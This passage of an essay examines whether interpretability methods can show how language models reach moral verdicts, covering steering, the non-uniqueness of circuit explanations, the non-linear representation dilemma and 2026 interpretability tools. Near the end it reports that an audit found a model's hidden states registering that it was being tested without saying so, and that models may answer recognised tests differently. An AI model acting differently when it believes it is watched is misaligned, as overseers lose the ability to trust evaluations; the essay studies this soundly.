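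This goes well beyond decoding, and it fits with what Liga and colleagues found, since a model can have information about which kind of moral issue it is dealing with and still use shared mechanisms to evaluate it. The control for social conventions matters because without it the directions might have represented norms in general. The directions might still partly reflect topic, since stories about loyalty and stories about sanctity usually differ in subject.

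Steering shows that a change along some direction can alter the model's answer, but a large enough push may put the network into a state that no text would produce. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model ordinarily relies on it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning with the same structure. But their human data are labels that people gave to posts, which are behavior. A model could learn to separate the five foundations because people write about them in different words, whatever cognition produces that writing. The same problem affects the suggestion that separate directions in models support theories that human morality has several distinct parts.

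### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Even complete access to a network may leave more than one explanation of what it does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The moral rule that the simple weighted sum could not reproduce has this form, because it calls an act wrong if exactly one of "means" and "consent" is true.

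A system could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and answer yes if either check succeeds. The two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that computed the function perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for logical operations that fitted the activity of each unit in a circuit. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations, or more than 45,000 in total.

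The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network. They searched for units that, under intervention, behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

These totals exaggerate the number of different procedures, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units. A network with spare capacity would also be expected to contain several circuits that could each produce the behavior alone. The success of two different algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the test involved interventions and was supposed to identify the algorithm the network uses.

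When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, which gives some support to the idea that broader tasks leave fewer solutions. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might differ from these toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale needs to show why.

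### When the translation does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about interventions. It concerns a test that works like this:

1. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as working out whether Ann consented.
2. The researcher runs the network on one case with consent and one without.
3. Information about consent may be spread over many units, so a function φ translates each hidden state into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to stand for consent.
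4. The researcher copies those numbers from the first case into the second, translates the result back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish.
5. The algorithm passes if the network's answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same change to its consent step.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network can pass this test perfectly. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

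A hidden state that is unique to one input identifies that input, so a sufficiently powerful φ can use it to calculate what the algorithm would have computed. φ⁻¹ can then produce a hidden state that leads to the required answer. Anderson's rival theories of mental imagery also depended on translating back and forth. Under these assumptions, both the rule and the weighted sum would fit any network that gives the right verdicts on the eight trolley vignettes.

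Experiments showed that this problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model had to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order in which the names occur. With a complicated translation φ, the algorithm fitted networks perfectly even when their parameters were random and they could not do the task at all. Those networks had not learned to check the order of names, so the perfect fit must have come from the translation.

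### Which explanations survive

One remedy is to restrict φ. Many researchers allow only linear functions, which can rotate the hidden state but can't compute much. In the task with the names, linear functions came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and the fit improved roughly as the model learned the task. Restricting φ to linear functions makes sense if networks store information along straight directions. Many researchers believe they do, but there is good evidence of exceptions. Sutter and colleagues also found that even linear functions sometimes fitted the algorithm better than the network performed the task.

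Another remedy is to test the explanation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ with one set of names and tested it with another, φ failed. If a researcher claims to have found where a model represents consent, a translation learned from cases about surgery should also work for cases about borrowing a car. This test rules out explanations that fit only the training cases, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is unique.

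Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Their title refers to researchers who showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard statistical methods of the time, the researchers found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. Similarly, several methods for inspecting networks produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. If an explanation fits a random network as well as a trained one, it isn't evidence of what the trained network learned.

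With these precautions, internal evidence could help with the trolley vignettes. Suppose a researcher has used only the original eight cases to find where a network represents means and consent. The researcher could then set means to 0.8 and consent to 0.4 inside the network, and would no longer have to assume that the network represents "agreed under heavy pressure" as 0.4. For these values, the weighted sum predicts "permissible" and the rule predicts "wrong".

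Researchers can also run Evans's test of which abilities disappear together as an experiment, by damaging a mechanism they suspect checks for consent and seeing whether several verdicts change or only one. In both experiments, they would have to make sure that the intervention didn't activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

An explanation that isn't unique may be enough for an engineer if it helps people predict and control the model. But it doesn't show whether the model reaches verdicts as people do, because rival explanations may give different answers to that question. If every surviving explanation includes a step at which the network computes whether someone consented, though, we have reason to believe that step occurs, even if we don't know what happens next.

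### What the tools can do in late 2026

Interpretability methods are improving, but the field has become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the original aim of Anthropic's team as fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team has shifted its priorities toward work that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have done better, and Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on them, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

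*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of these translation tools. One language model turns a hidden state into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model's hidden states sometimes represented that it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. A study of moral verdicts could have the same problem, since a model might answer a famous vignette differently if it recognizes the vignette as a test.

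The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. A description that mentions consent would also be a form of decoding, so a researcher would still have to intervene on the model to find out whether consent affected the verdict.

Tools for looking inside a model matter more as its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to how it reaches its answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can reach a moral verdict that way, the rationale it gives may leave out most of the process.

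Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks earlier networks looked tangled largely because of fixable problems with their design and the tools used to study them. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers will need complicated translations less, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem will be less of a threat in practice. Researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a verdict.

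### Describing people in the same terms

Even if researchers agreed on how a model reaches its verdicts, they would need an equally detailed description of how people reach theirs to tell whether the two processes are the same. Attention heads and sparse features have no known counterparts in the brain, and nobody can copy the activity of a few thousand neurons from one judgment a person makes into another.

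A coarser comparison is possible but proves less. In brain-imaging studies that Yu and colleagues cite, different moral concerns produce overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity in people. The models' representations of the five foundations are also partly shared and partly separate. But any system that distinguishes five kinds of case must process them somewhat differently, and most systems would reuse some parts. Two systems could therefore resemble each other in this way while using very different procedures.

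Psychologists have long disagreed about whether moral judgment in people is separate from other kinds of evaluation. The shared machinery in the ten heads seems to fit better with the view that it isn't. But until that dispute is settled, we can't say whether this makes the models more like us or less. Liga and colleagues say that they are describing models and take no side in the dispute.

It may be more useful to describe both systems by how their parts affect verdicts. One way would be to use the two quantities from process dissociation, concern for outcomes (U) and aversion to harm (D), which Conway and Gawronski changed separately in people. Researchers could estimate U and D for a model, then look for one component whose removal lowers only U and another whose removal lowers only D.

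If they found both, the two inclinations would be separable in the model, as they seem to be in people. If every removal that lowered one also lowered the other, that would be evidence that the model and people are organized differently. This is quite possible, since removing the ten heads weakened every kind of evaluation that Liga and colleagues tested. But even separable inclinations wouldn't show which one takes precedence in the model or in people.
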